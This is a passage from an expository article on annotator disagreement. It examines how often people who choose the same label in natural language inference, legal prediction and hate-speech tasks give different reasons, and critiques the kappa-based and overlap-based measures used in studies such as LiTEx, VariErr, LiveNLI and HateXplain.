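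Word overlap can also be high when the reasons differ. *LiTEx* contrasts "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" with "Tall and short are not the same." They share five words and have an F1 of 0.53. The taxonomy nevertheless puts them in separate categories, because one appeals to a logical impossibility and the other to what two words mean. (Whether that is a real difference in reasons is debatable, but it is a larger one than any between the two remarks about phone numbers.)

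Sentence-embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning rather than wording. A program trained on a large amount of text turns each explanation into a list of several hundred numbers, and explanations with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually compare the lists with the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and the denominator is 5 × 5 = 25, so the cosine is 0.96. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.

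This would score "wrong phone numbers" as similar to the longer version. But explanations of the same item are nearly always about the same things, so they will be fairly similar even when the reasons conflict. In the VariErr data, Hong and colleagues found that the average cosine fell only from 0.53 on items where four annotators all chose the same label to 0.48 on items where the four chose three different labels. They also compared the parts of speech in each explanation and found single-word overlap of between 70% and 89%, which probably reflects English grammar more than the annotators' reasons.

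A computer can produce thousands of similarity scores without anybody reading the explanations. The scores are useful for spotting broad trends, but it is hard to tell from a cosine similarity of 0.5 whether two people had the same reason.

### Sorting explanations into categories

Alternatively, a person can read the explanations and decide whether the reasons agree. Jiang and colleagues did this informally when they looked for items on which annotators had given the same label with "very different explanations." The eight *LiTEx* categories make the decision more systematic, and each has a guiding question for the coder.

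| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two expressions picking out the same person or thing | The person biking is the man in the premise |
| Syntactic | The same meaning in a different sentence structure | The hypothesis rephrases the premise |
| Semantic | The meanings of words | A red plaid hat is a type of hat |
| Pragmatic | Something the text implies | A girl who takes off her shoes is barefoot |
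| Absence of mention | Something the premise leaves out | The premise says nothing about a lake |
| Logical structure conflict | Logical constraints, such as numbers that cannot both be right | Three is not two |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts | Not all houses have swimming pools |
| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs and likely causes | A blue dress doesn't make a girl a flower girl |

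The first six categories rely on the text and the last two on world knowledge. The taxonomy's creators developed it on explanations from e-SNLI. They randomly sampled 1,002 items, each with three explanations, and split any explanation that seemed to contain more than one inference, which increased the total from 3,006 to 3,108. One trained coder then assigned each explanation to a single category.

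Two coders independently categorized 201 explanations from 67 further items to test whether different people would sort them the same way. They chose the same category for 89% of the explanations, with a kappa of 0.862. Hong and colleagues later repeated the check with 100 explanations from each of two other datasets and got kappas of 0.828 for LiveNLI and 0.792 for VariErr.

This is good agreement for such a subtle task, though some categories are much easier to tell apart than others. Coders rarely disagreed about absence of mention, but they often confused factual with inferential knowledge. This is understandable, since knowing whether houses usually have swimming pools could count as either. In the LiveNLI check, one coder put 6 explanations in the semantic category and the other put 16. The e-SNLI check included no coreference explanations, so it doesn't show how reliably people recognize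 them.

These kappas measure how consistently two coders sort the same explanation, not how often two annotators have the same reason. Inconsistent coding still limits what a study of annotators can find. If a coder misplaces one explanation in ten, independently and into scattered categories, then the explanations of two annotators with the same reason would both end up in the right category only about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Most of the other 19% would look like differences between the annotators.

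A computer can do some of the sorting. After training on half of the *LiTEx* explanations, BERT, a small language model, chose the same category as the human coder for 70% of the other half. Always guessing the most common category would have matched the coder 31% of the time.

### When highlights and explanations disagree

Comparing annotators' highlights can suggest that they had the same reason when their explanations show that they didn't, and vice versa. In *LiTEx*, two people both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" but for different reasons, so their highlights have an F1, an IoU and a kappa of 1. Other annotators mark different words for essentially the same reason.

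Two annotators can have the same reason for an answer but mark different words. One question from Jakobsen and colleagues is where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. One person might mark "people standing" and another "a line outside." The two phrases have no words in common, but both people could have been picturing a bus queue.

*LiTEx* reports a more systematic test that held the reason fixed. Two annotators were given 201 e-SNLI items, each with its label and an explanation written by someone else, and highlighted the parts of the text that supported the explanation. Their highlights had an IoU of 0.889 with each other. Against the highlights in the original dataset, one annotator's IoU was 0.659 and the other's was 0.712.

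People who read the same explanation mark nearly the same words, but these often differ slightly from the words originally highlighted with that explanation. This may be partly because the original workers were told to highlight before explaining and could mark words only in certain places. If an IoU of about 0.7 is normal when the reason is identical, then an IoU of 0.7 between two annotators is not evidence that their reasons differ.

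Highlights are probably least informative when a reason depends on something outside the text. In the e-SNLI data, explanations based on factual or inferential knowledge came with short highlights, while syntactic explanations came with the longest ones. An annotator can't mark anything in the dealer's statement that shows how Ivan knows what the dealer intended.

### Combining labels and reasons

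Once every explanation has a category, researchers can measure how often annotators who agree on the label also agree on the category. The simplest measure is the share of annotator pairs whose explanations have the same category. On the item about the author's hunches, the four LiveNLI annotators formed six pairs, two of which shared a category, so category agreement was 2/6, or 0.33. Four VariErr annotators explained the same item, and three of them pointed to an omission, which makes three matching pairs out of six, or 0.5. With so few annotators, one person's choice changes the score a lot, so these scores mean little until they are averaged over many items.

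To correct for chance, Hong and colleagues use two conditional kappas:

- κ(T | L) is the kappa for *categories*, calculated only on items where two annotators chose the same label. (T stands for taxonomy and L for label.)
- κ(L | T) is the kappa for *labels*, calculated only on items where their explanations fall into the same category.

Suppose two annotators label and explain 100 items. They choose the same label on 80, and on 48 of those 80 their explanations are also in the same category. Observed category agreement is 48/80 = 0.6. If chance agreement on these items is 0.4, then:

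κ(T | L) = (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.33

The annotators chose the same label for 80 of the 100 items, but for 32 of those 80 they gave different kinds of reason. Across the 80 items, their agreement on reasons is only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Now suppose the explanations also share a category on 6 of the 20 items where the labels differ. The categories then match on 54 items, and the labels match on 48 of those, or 89%. If chance agreement on labels is also 0.4, κ(L | T) is 0.81.

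Before the correction for chance, the figures behind 0.33 and 0.81 both describe the same 48 items, first as a share of the 80 label matches and then as a share of the 54 category matches. The second share is larger because there were fewer category matches than label matches, which will usually be the case with eight categories and only three labels. The gap between 0.33 and 0.81 therefore doesn't show that reasons determine labels much more than labels determine reasons, although Hong and colleagues say something like this about their own data, where κ(L | T) was also the higher of the two.

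### Chance agreement among matching labels

The chance level in κ(T | L) has to be calculated from the items where the labels match, and it can be quite different from the level for the whole dataset. If chance agreement on categories were 0.25 over all 100 items, using that figure by mistake would raise the kappa from 0.33 to 0.47.

Chance levels also vary between pairs of annotators, because each annotator tends to favor certain kinds of reasons. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Based on the category shares Hong and colleagues report, those two would match by chance about 16% of the time. Two VariErr annotators who both often pointed to omissions would match by chance about 24% of the time.

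A less obvious problem is that some reasons are closely tied to particular labels. For instance, two annotators who both choose neutral will often both cite an omission. Suppose two annotators agree on the labels of 80 items, 40 neutral and 40 entailment. They both cite an omission for every neutral item, but for each entailment item, each annotator flips a coin to choose between a semantic and a syntactic reason.

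The annotators match on all 40 neutral items and on about 20 of the entailment items, so observed agreement is 60/80 = 0.75. Each annotator uses absence of mention half the time and the other two categories a quarter of the time each, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. Kappa is therefore 0.6, which looks reasonably good.

But on the entailment items alone, agreement is at chance, so kappa is 0. On the neutral items, both annotators give the same reason for every item, so chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The whole 0.6 comes from the link between the label and the reason. Calculating kappa separately for each label would show this.

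Comparing rationales only on items with matching labels also changes the sample. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited annotators from six demographic groups and compared their highlights only where all six groups chose the same label, since people who choose different labels can be expected to mark different words. This is reasonable, but it left 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 movie reviews and 161 of 500 common-sense questions. These are presumably the easier items, so rationale agreement on them may be a poor guide to agreement on the rest.

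### Broad and narrow categories

Merging two categories can never turn a match into a mismatch, so it either raises raw agreement or leaves it the same. If all eight *LiTEx* categories were merged into one, raw agreement would be 100%.

Kappa is less predictable, because merging categories also raises chance agreement. Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that any set of three or more categories, except in trivial cases, contains one pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it. In the paper's example, the father and mother in each of 200 couples chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child.

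| Categories | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Types 1, 2 and 3 kept separate | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Types 1 and 2 merged | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Types 1 and 3 merged | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Types 2 and 3 merged | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Merging types 1 and 2 raised raw agreement the most, but it was also the only merger that lowered kappa. A merger's effect on kappa depends on how often people mix up the two categories compared with how often they would by chance. Parents split between types 1 and 2 on 12% of children, when chance would produce 33%, so they were good at telling those types apart, and merging them discarded that information. They split between types 2 and 3 on 8% of children, when chance would produce 9%, so they could barely distinguish those types and little was lost by merging them.

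Merging categories usually raises kappa, because people tend to merge the ones that annotators confuse. *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web* began with five grades of reliability for health web pages, but the annotators couldn't distinguish "probably" from "possibly". Reducing the five grades to three raised one pair's agreement from 0.47 to 0.70 and their kappa from 0.30 to 0.44. Kappa also rose for every other pair.

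The annotators hadn't changed their minds about any of the pages. In the same way, merging factual and inferential knowledge would probably raise agreement on reasons in NLI without making anyone's reasons more alike. A figure for category agreement therefore means little without a description of the categories, and it helps to know whether they separate the reasons that matter. Ruth and Ivan would agree perfectly under a scheme with a single category for "the dealer lied", but not at all under one that separated falsehood from intent.

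### One reason from each person

Most of these measures assume that each annotator has one reason per label. Hong and colleagues put each explanation only in its most prominent category, which they acknowledge is a limitation. An annotator who had three reasons but wrote down one will appear to disagree with someone who wrote down another of the three.

One explanation can also contain another, as in Jiang and colleagues' example of two neutral explanations. If each explanation gets only one category, the only possible scores are 0 and 1. Allowing several categories per explanation could capture partial agreement. For example, if one person's explanation were semantic and factual and the other's only semantic, they would share one category out of two, for an IoU of 0.5.

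VariErr offers some evidence of how much this matters, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues also asked the annotators to judge one another's explanations. At least two of the other three annotators accepted 1,601 of the 1,933 explanations, or 83%. In one item, the premise is that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert people or expand their territory, and the hypothesis is that they helped with both. Three annotators based their contradiction label on both conversion and territory, while the fourth mentioned only territory. The other three all accepted the fourth annotator's explanation. (Its author, looking at it again later, wasn't sure.)

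The 83% figure overstates how readily people accept *different* reasons, since many of the explanations they judged were close to their own. Accepting a reason is also easier than thinking of it, and doesn't show that the reason influenced the person's choice of label. Still, a mismatch between two written reasons is weak evidence that either person would reject the other's. Suppose two annotators accept the same four reasons for a label and each writes down one at random. Their written reasons will match 25% of the time. If each judged all four reasons instead, they would agree on every one.

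## How often do annotators who agree on a label give different reasons?

Most direct measurements of how often annotators give different reasons for the same label come from NLI. They range from one item in eight to three in five, largely because researchers set different standards for what counts as a different reason.

| Explanations | Who is compared | Same label, different reasons |
|---|---|---|
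| LiveNLI, read informally by Jiang and colleagues | At least ten annotators per item | 16 of 122 items (13%) |
| VariErr, sorted into categories by Hong and colleagues | Pairs of annotators, on items where all four chose the same label | 24% of pairs |
| LiveNLI, sorted into categories by Hong and colleagues | Pairs of annotators, on items where all four chose the same label | 38% of pairs |
| e-SNLI, sorted into categories in *LiTEx* | Three workers explaining a label they were given | 613 of 1,002 items (61%) |

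Shares of pairs and shares of items are not directly comparable. If three of four annotators give one kind of reason and the fourth gives another, the item contains different reasons, but half of its six pairs still match. The 24% of VariErr pairs with different reasons could therefore come from between 24% and 48% of the unanimous items, and the 38% of LiveNLI pairs from between 38% and 76%.

### Two routes to the same label

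LiveNLI was the first attempt to count how often annotators give different reasons for the same label. Jiang and colleagues recruited 48 native English speakers through the crowdworking company Surge AI and collected 1,415 explanations. They mostly chose items that people were known to read differently. Five earlier annotators had labeled the 122 items. Only two agreed on the label for 60 items, three agreed for 50, and all five agreed for 12.

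Annotators disagreed on labels even among those 12 items. In one, the premise is that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original annotators chose neutral, but some LiveNLI annotators chose entailment, and one explained that museums generally attract many people.

Jiang and colleagues treated two explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. They found 16 cases in which annotators chose the same label for very different reasons, and describe two ways this can happen.

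Annotators may disagree about the question that the hypothesis answers, which linguists call the "question under discussion." In one item, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. One annotator was mainly asking whether the following is large, and chose neutral because a majority of pundits could be just two out of three. Another was mainly asking whether the stance explains the following, and chose neutral because the pundits might follow him for some other reason.

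If the hypothesis said only that Stephanopoulos has a very large pundit following, the first annotator's objection would still apply but the second's would not, so the second might choose entailment. Jiang and colleagues found that differences over the question under discussion helped explain why *labels* varied on 28 of the 122 items.

Annotators may also make different assumptions about what a phrase refers to. In the example of the speaker who was sick of winter, two annotators chose contradiction, but only one of them thought both sentences had to be about the same season. A third annotator agreed with the other that the seasons could differ, but chose neutral because someone who hates winter might still complain about summer's heat.

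The 13% figure is probably low. Ten annotators form 45 pairs per item, so there are many chances to find two people with different reasons, and Jiang and colleagues must have defined "very different" strictly. Hong and colleagues found far more variation in the same dataset, LiveNLI, when they sorted its explanations into categories.

The instructions may have made annotators' reasons differ more. Annotators had to write at least ten words, add new information and avoid simply repeating the sentences. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that the explanations averaged 28.7 tokens, compared with 13.3 in e-SNLI. Two people who would both have written "it doesn't say" had to be more specific, and may have given different reasons as a result.

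### When the label is supplied

The workers behind the 61% figure didn't choose their labels, and the share depends on which label they had to explain:

| Supplied label | Items | Explanations in more than one category |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 345 | 78% |
| Contradiction | 330 | 57% |
| Neutral | 327 | 48% |

Explanations for neutral labels probably vary least because one reason, that the premise doesn't mention something, fits so many neutral items. Explanations for entailment can fall into several similar categories. An annotator who thinks the hypothesis restates the premise could mention the sentence structure or the meanings of the words, and these explanations would go into different categories.

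Some of the 61% comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They split the long explanations, which added 102 explanations to the total and meant that a single worker could contribute two categories to an item. This could have affected at most 102 items, and even if all of them had more than one category only because of the splitting, the share would still be 51%.

Coding errors could also make identical reasons look different. The coders' 89% agreement is about what one would expect if each independently misplaced 6% of explanations. At that rate, three explanations giving the same reason would end up in more than one category about 16% of the time, which is enough to matter but far below 61%.

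### Who wrote the VariErr explanations?

VariErr is a better source than e-SNLI because its annotators explained their own labels. In a later paper, Hong and colleagues describe VariErr's explanations inconsistently, calling them "model-generated" but also writing that the same people provided the labels and the explanations.

In the original paper, Weber-Genzel and colleagues write that the four annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, each spent about 26 hours labeling the items and explaining their labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* also treats the explanations as the annotators' own. "Model-generated" is evidently a slip. Correcting it is important because agreement among explanations from a language model would be weak evidence of why people chose their labels.

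The second round, in which the annotators judged their own and one another's explanations, took each of them about 15 hours and produced 7,732 judgments. The overall results hide a difference between labels:

| Label | Explanations | Endorsed by their own author | Accepted by at least two of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 977 | 94% | 88% |
| Entailment | 554 | 84% | 81% |
| Contradiction | 402 | 82% | 74% |

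Annotators were least likely to abandon explanations for neutral, perhaps because it is hard to dispute that the text leaves something open. They were more likely to abandon explanations for contradiction. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." Two other annotators accepted this reason, but the one who gave it later rejected it, presumably after noticing that a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one.

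When two annotators give different reasons for the same label, one of the reasons may be a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed the second round to find mistakes and did not count how often valid reasons for the same label differed. Hong and colleagues came closer to such a count by sorting all the explanations into categories.

### Unanimous and divided items

Hong and colleagues grouped items by how four annotators' labels split, then measured how often pairs of annotators gave the same category of reason. The item counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

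| How the four labels split | VariErr items | Category agreement | LiveNLI items | Category agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 133 | 0.76 | 25 | 0.62 |
| Three and one | 88 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.56 |
| Two and two | 71 | 0.56 | 27 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 12 | 0.50 | 23 | 0.54 |

The top row shows most clearly how often annotators who agree on a label give different reasons, because every pair of annotators on those items chose the same label. In the other rows, category agreement also includes pairs who chose different labels.

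In VariErr, category agreement falls steadily as the labels become more divided. The last drop is uncertain, however, because only 12 items had the most divided labels. If all four annotators had given the same category of reason on one more of those items, instead of four different ones, the average would have been 0.58, higher than the 0.56 in the row above.

In LiveNLI, the fall is only from 0.62 to 0.54, and items with a two-two split have higher category agreement than items with a three-one split. Label agreement in LiveNLI is therefore a poor predictor of whether annotators gave the same kind of reason. The annotators and their instructions may explain the difference between the datasets as much as the items do. VariErr asked four people with similar training for one sentence per label, while LiveNLI asked crowdworkers to elaborate.

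Some of the differences in the top row are trivial. For example, all four VariErr annotators chose entailment for the premise "It is, as you see, highly magnified" and the hypothesis that it is plain to see that it is amplified. One wrote that the statement is a paraphrase of the context, which the coder classified as syntactic, and another wrote that both suggest it is magnified, which the coder classified as semantic. These two reasons would probably lead to the same label on any new case. Reasons in the same category can also differ substantially, as with the two annotators who both relied on background knowledge about the author's hunches, so the true share of different reasons could be higher or lower than 24%.

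### Annotators' habits

Annotators also differed in the kinds of reason they tended to give. The table shows how often each annotator chose neutral and used the two most common kinds of reason. The LiveNLI annotators are the same A to D who labeled the item about the author's hunches.

| Annotator | Chose neutral | Pointed to an omission | Used inferential knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr 0 | 52% | 44% | 14% |
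| VariErr 1 | 56% | 38% | 18% |
| VariErr 2 | 59% | 28% | 30% |
| VariErr 3 | 44% | 33% | 12% |
| LiveNLI A | 34% | 27% | 20% |
| LiveNLI B | 26% | 9% | 54% |
| LiveNLI C | 52% | 26% | 26% |
| LiveNLI D | 28% | 23% | 16% |

These habits would not be visible from the labels alone. VariErr annotator 2 chose neutral more often than the other three but was the least likely to point to an omission, the standard reason for choosing neutral. LiveNLI annotators A and B chose entailment 39% and 40% of the time, but B was nearly three times as likely to use inferential knowledge. Annotator D gave syntactic reasons in 22% of explanations, compared with 4% to 6% for the other three.

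A and B's habits show up in the item about Henry R. Wray, whose telephone number differs between the premise and the hypothesis. Both chose contradiction. A wrote that the two numbers don't match. B acknowledged that Wray could have several numbers but thought the one in the premise was probably his only contact number, since it was connected to his business. If the premise had said his office had several lines, B's reason would no longer support contradiction, but the numbers would still differ.

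A must have assumed, as B did, that one number rules out the other, or the mismatch wouldn't matter. The two may therefore reason the same way, with B more inclined to write such assumptions down. Hong and colleagues describe the annotators as having distinct reasoning strategies, but their results would look much the same if the annotators had distinct ways of writing explanations. Asking A whether Wray could have a second number would help distinguish these possibilities.

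### Do reasons predict labels better than labels predict reasons?

In both datasets, the conditional kappa for labels, κ(L | T), was higher than the one for categories, κ(T | L). Hong and colleagues conclude that annotators who give the same category of reason are very likely to choose the same label, but those who choose the same label often give different categories of reason.

An early version of the paper explained this as a two-step process in which annotators reason first and then choose a label. The published version drops the two steps but still calls reasoning the dominant source of variation. The kappas can't show whether the reasoning or the label came first, because they would be the same if every annotator had picked a label on instinct and then looked for a reason.

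Having eight categories but only three labels could produce this asymmetry by making category matches rarer than label matches. The averages for the four groups of items make it possible to check whether they were rarer. When labels split three to one, three of the six pairs match on the label. A two-two split gives two matching pairs, and a two-one-one split gives one. Weighting each group by its number of items gives:

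| | Pairs with the same label | Pairs with the same category |
|---|---|---|
| VariErr | 67% | 66% |
| LiveNLI | 50% | 58% |

Category matches were about as common as label matches in VariErr and more common in LiveNLI, so the larger number of categories doesn't explain the asymmetry in these data.

These figures also cast doubt on the asymmetry, because before any correction for chance, the rarer kind of match must be the better predictor of the other. In VariErr, the two should predict each other almost equally well. In LiveNLI, label matches are rarer, so matching labels should predict matching categories about 1.15 times as well as the reverse, but Hong and colleagues report the opposite.

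Correcting for chance is unlikely to reverse the asymmetry. Across the LiveNLI explanations, two annotators would match by chance on about a third of labels but on less than a fifth of categories, so the correction should lower label agreement more. The kappas may come from a somewhat different set of explanations than the averages, since LiveNLI annotators could choose more than one label for an item. Without knowing whether the sets differ, it would be unwise to rely on the asymmetry as evidence that reasons drive labels.

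The categories also make it easier to predict labels from reasons, because some are closely tied to one label, as omissions are to neutral and logical conflicts are to contradiction. Suppose every category went with exactly one label, and entailment had two categories, syntactic and semantic. Annotators who gave the same category of reason would always agree on the label. But annotators who agreed on entailment could be choosing between syntactic and semantic reasons at random, so agreement on the label would be a poor guide to agreement on the category. The category scheme would produce this asymmetry however people reasoned.

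Real explanations are not that tidy, as D showed by choosing contradiction because of an omission. But omissions and logical conflicts account for 37% to 53% of each VariErr annotator's explanations, compared with 12% to 39% in LiveNLI, which may partly explain why both kappas were higher in VariErr. The coder for *LiTEx* could also see each label while choosing a category, and Hong and colleagues followed the same general procedure. A coder who sees "neutral" next to an ambiguous explanation may be more inclined to read it as pointing to an omission.

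A fairer test would include only factual and inferential knowledge, which are spread roughly evenly across the three labels. If annotators who both relied on background knowledge still agreed on the label much more often than chance, the category's definition wouldn't explain the link between matching reasons and matching labels.

### The same person with different evidence

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) compared each annotator's responses to the same hypothesis when the premise was a photo caption and when it was the photograph itself. The study used 225 NLI items, all originally labeled neutral, whose premises were originally captions for photographs. Five annotators judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph, and explained their label each time. Other items came in between to make the first judgment less likely to influence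 the second.

The researchers then compared each annotator's two explanations for the 170 items where the amount or makeup of disagreement had changed between versions. With five annotators per item, this made 850 pairs of explanations.

| | Similar reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 234 | 157 |
| **Different label** | 14 | 414 |

The other 31 pairs fit none of these patterns. One of the researchers sorted all 850 pairs, and a second independently sorted 101 of them and agreed with the first on 89%, with a kappa of 0.74.

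When annotators chose the same label with the caption and with the photograph, they changed their reason 40% of the time (157 of 391). For example, one annotator chose contradiction with the caption because a girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and with the photograph because the girl's parents weren't in it.

Annotators rarely changed the label but kept the reason. In one of the 14 cases, an annotator chose neutral for the caption because the people "could be in Colorado," then chose contradiction for the photograph because there was no evidence that it was Colorado. Both explanations depend on whether the place can be identified. Like D's explanation about the hunches, the second treats a lack of evidence for the hypothesis as evidence against it.

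Here, too, matching reasons predict matching labels better than the reverse. Annotators who kept a similar reason kept the label 94% of the time, while those who kept the label kept a similar reason only 60% of the time. This time, the difference arises simply because annotators kept their reasons less often than their labels.

The 40% doesn't estimate how often two people give different reasons for the same label on the same item, because the evidence changed between the two judgments, and a photograph often supplies a reason that its caption couldn't. Some people might also have given a different reason after reading the caption a second time, but the study didn't test this. The shares also may not hold for all 225 items, because the study selected the 170 on which the disagreement had changed. It left out 28 items whose distribution of labels stayed the same and 27 on which all five annotators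 switched together from one label to another.

One item shows how different reasons for the same label can lead to disagreement later. The caption is "A man, a gun, and a dog," and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. All five annotators chose neutral, but they gave three different reasons: it was unclear whether the man was a hunter, whether he was posing, or whether the dog was his. The photograph didn't resolve all three questions. After seeing it, one annotator chose entailment because the man was hunting, two chose contradiction because he was shooting rather than posing, and two still chose neutral.

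## Does the gap also appear in legal, moral and cross-group judgments?

Researchers who study law, medicine or hate speech rarely ask annotators to write explanations. More often, annotators highlight text or tick features on a list. Many researchers also compare reasons on every item, including items where the labels differ, so a low score for rationale agreement doesn't by itself show that people reached the same verdict for different reasons.

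### Human rights cases

The two experts in *From Dissonance to Insights* marked facts in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Both knew the court well, one as a former case lawyer there and the other as a former trainee. In each case, somebody alleged that a government had violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. For each article, the experts predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. The kappas for the 76 pairings of a case and an article were mostly low:

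| Kappa between the experts' highlights | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | 3 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 22 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 38 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13 |

Up to six of the 22 scores between 0 and 0.2 mean very little. In three pairings, only one expert marked anything, which makes kappa exactly 0 whatever that expert marked. In another three, neither expert marked anything, so they agreed that no facts were relevant, but the formula for kappa gives 0/0. The highest score in the study was 0.56, so the researchers can't have counted these three as perfect agreement.

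In some of the 76 pairings, the experts predicted different outcomes. The researchers compared these with the rest and found a mean kappa of 0.225 for one group and 0.341 for the other, but the paper is unclear about which group had which. Based on its description of the coding, 0.341 is the mean for pairings with the same prediction. In the discussion, however, the researchers attribute 0.341 to pairings with different predictions and call the result surprising.

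The discussion is almost certainly right. For the two groups to average 0.24 overall, the group with 0.341 must contain only about a dozen pairings. Two specialists could easily disagree on a dozen of 76 yes-or-no predictions, but if they had agreed on only a dozen, they would have agreed far less often than two people flipping coins.

When the experts predicted the same outcome, the mean kappa between their highlights was only about 0.23. Their highlights matched somewhat more when they predicted different outcomes. The experts suggested that in those cases they might have picked the same facts but interpreted them differently, much as annotators A and D both noticed an omission in the item about the author's hunches but chose different labels. With only a dozen pairings, the difference could be due to chance.

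The researchers also classified the reasons experts might disagree. Some causes lie in the data: the law allows several readings, the facts are badly written up, or the annotators lack context. Others lie in the annotators, who may be careless, have different opinions and backgrounds, or change their minds over time, as courts may too. The researchers tested several of these causes using measurable proxies.

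| Possible cause | Stand-in | Mean kappa when present | Mean kappa when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several readings of the law | The judges' vote was split | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Several readings of the law | The court listed it as a key case | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Missing context | The court's database omitted the allegation | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Missing context | The allegation concerned Article 6, on fair trials | 0.15 | 0.26 |
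| Personal judgment | The experts predicted different outcomes | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Agreement also tended to be lower in cases with more paragraphs of facts (a correlation of −0.27). It tended to be higher in cases with split votes, perhaps because the law had settled by the time the experts read the cases.

Missing context affected agreement the most. The court's database tends to omit secondary allegations. The researchers restored them by hand, but the experts still said they needed to know which allegations were the main ones. They also didn't know which part of Article 6 an applicant was relying on. Two experts with the same understanding of a fair trial might therefore have marked different facts, one about how long the trial took and the other about whether the judge was biased.

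The low agreement also makes it hard to judge whether a program makes its predictions for the right reasons. The researchers tested six versions of a program that predicts violations, and the words that most influenced its predictions had kappas of 0.09 to 0.12 with the experts' highlights. Giving the program the text of the relevant article improved its predictions, from an average F1 of about 0.76 to 0.81, but hardly changed these kappas. The researchers suggest that the program "might be right for the wrong reasons." That may be true, but even a program that highlighted exactly the same words as one expert would have a mean kappa of only 0.24 with the other.

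### Six social groups

Jakobsen and colleagues compared reasons only on items that all six of their groups had labeled the same way. The items were customer reviews, movie reviews and common-sense questions. The groups were crowdworkers who were Black, Latino or white, and either under 36 or over 37. After exclusions, 744 people contributed 7,458 annotations, about ten each.

White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar on both kinds of review, but not on the common-sense questions. Agreement on highlights was highest for customer reviews and lowest for common-sense questions, so people could agree that the answer was "bus depot" without agreeing on which words in the question pointed to it.

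These results are weak evidence that the groups reason differently, because only one person from each group annotated each item. If a young Black annotator and an older white annotator highlighted different words, there was no second young Black annotator to compare with the first, and two people from the same group might have differed just as much.

Averaging over many items helps, but each group had only 26 annotators for the movie reviews. Three people with unusual highlighting habits would have supplied more than a tenth of their group's highlights. The error bars come from matching the same highlights with different partners 20 times, so they show how much the results depend on the pairing, not how much they would change with different annotators.

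The groups were also more clearly defined than the populations they came from. Many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino described themselves as white in the survey. Jakobsen and colleagues replaced participants whose survey answers didn't match their listing, though they noted that the mismatches weren't necessarily errors.

They then compared the groups' highlights with those of 16 language models, and report that the models generally matched older and white annotators best. For one method of extracting a model's highlights, they give an average F1 of 0.29 and an average gap of 0.054 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. But they made the models' highlights about as long as people's, and random highlights of that length would score about 0.3. Because the average is so close to chance, the gap may reflect how many words each group marked more than whose reasoning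 the models share.

### Hate speech

*HateXplain* (2020) is a widely used collection of about 20,000 social media posts, each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. Later papers often cite its Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 but differ on what it measures. It measures label agreement, because the original paper gives the figure when explaining how annotators voted on labels, before describing the highlights.

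*Learning to Explain* nevertheless presents 0.46 as agreement on highlights and attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of hate speech. People may well find it harder to agree on which words make a post hateful, but 0.46 measures agreement on labels, so it isn't evidence of this.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports separate alphas for labels and highlights on several datasets, including HateBRXplain. That dataset contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts labeled as offensive or not.

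| Dataset | Alpha for labels | Alpha for highlights |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Alpha for labels treats each post as one decision, while alpha for highlights treats each word as one, so comparing the two does not show that annotators agreed more on reasons than on labels in the first dataset and less in the second.

The HateXplain annotators also highlighted words only after the vote, to justify the majority label, and they weren't always the voters. The highlights are easier to compare because they all concern the same label, but as with e-SNLI, they don't show why the voters chose that label.

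Researchers often combine the highlights by majority vote too. Suppose all three annotators mark a slur, one of them also marks a threat, and another marks an insult about the target's religion. Only the slur gets a majority, so the combined highlight makes it look as if everyone relied on the slur alone. Muscato and colleagues recommend keeping the share of annotators who marked each word, which would preserve the threat and the insult at one third each.

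In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) instead asked native speakers to break down what just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages imply. The annotators recorded whom each comment is about, whether it attributes a situation, a quality or a behavior to them, and whether this is positive or negative. They also recorded what the comment's author, the public and an expert would think of the claim.

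This can distinguish between reasons that would produce the same highlight. One of the paper's examples is the comment "white people invented civilization." Two annotators could both call it toxic and highlight all four words. One might object that it makes a flattering claim about one group that experts would reject, and the other that it implies other groups achieved nothing.

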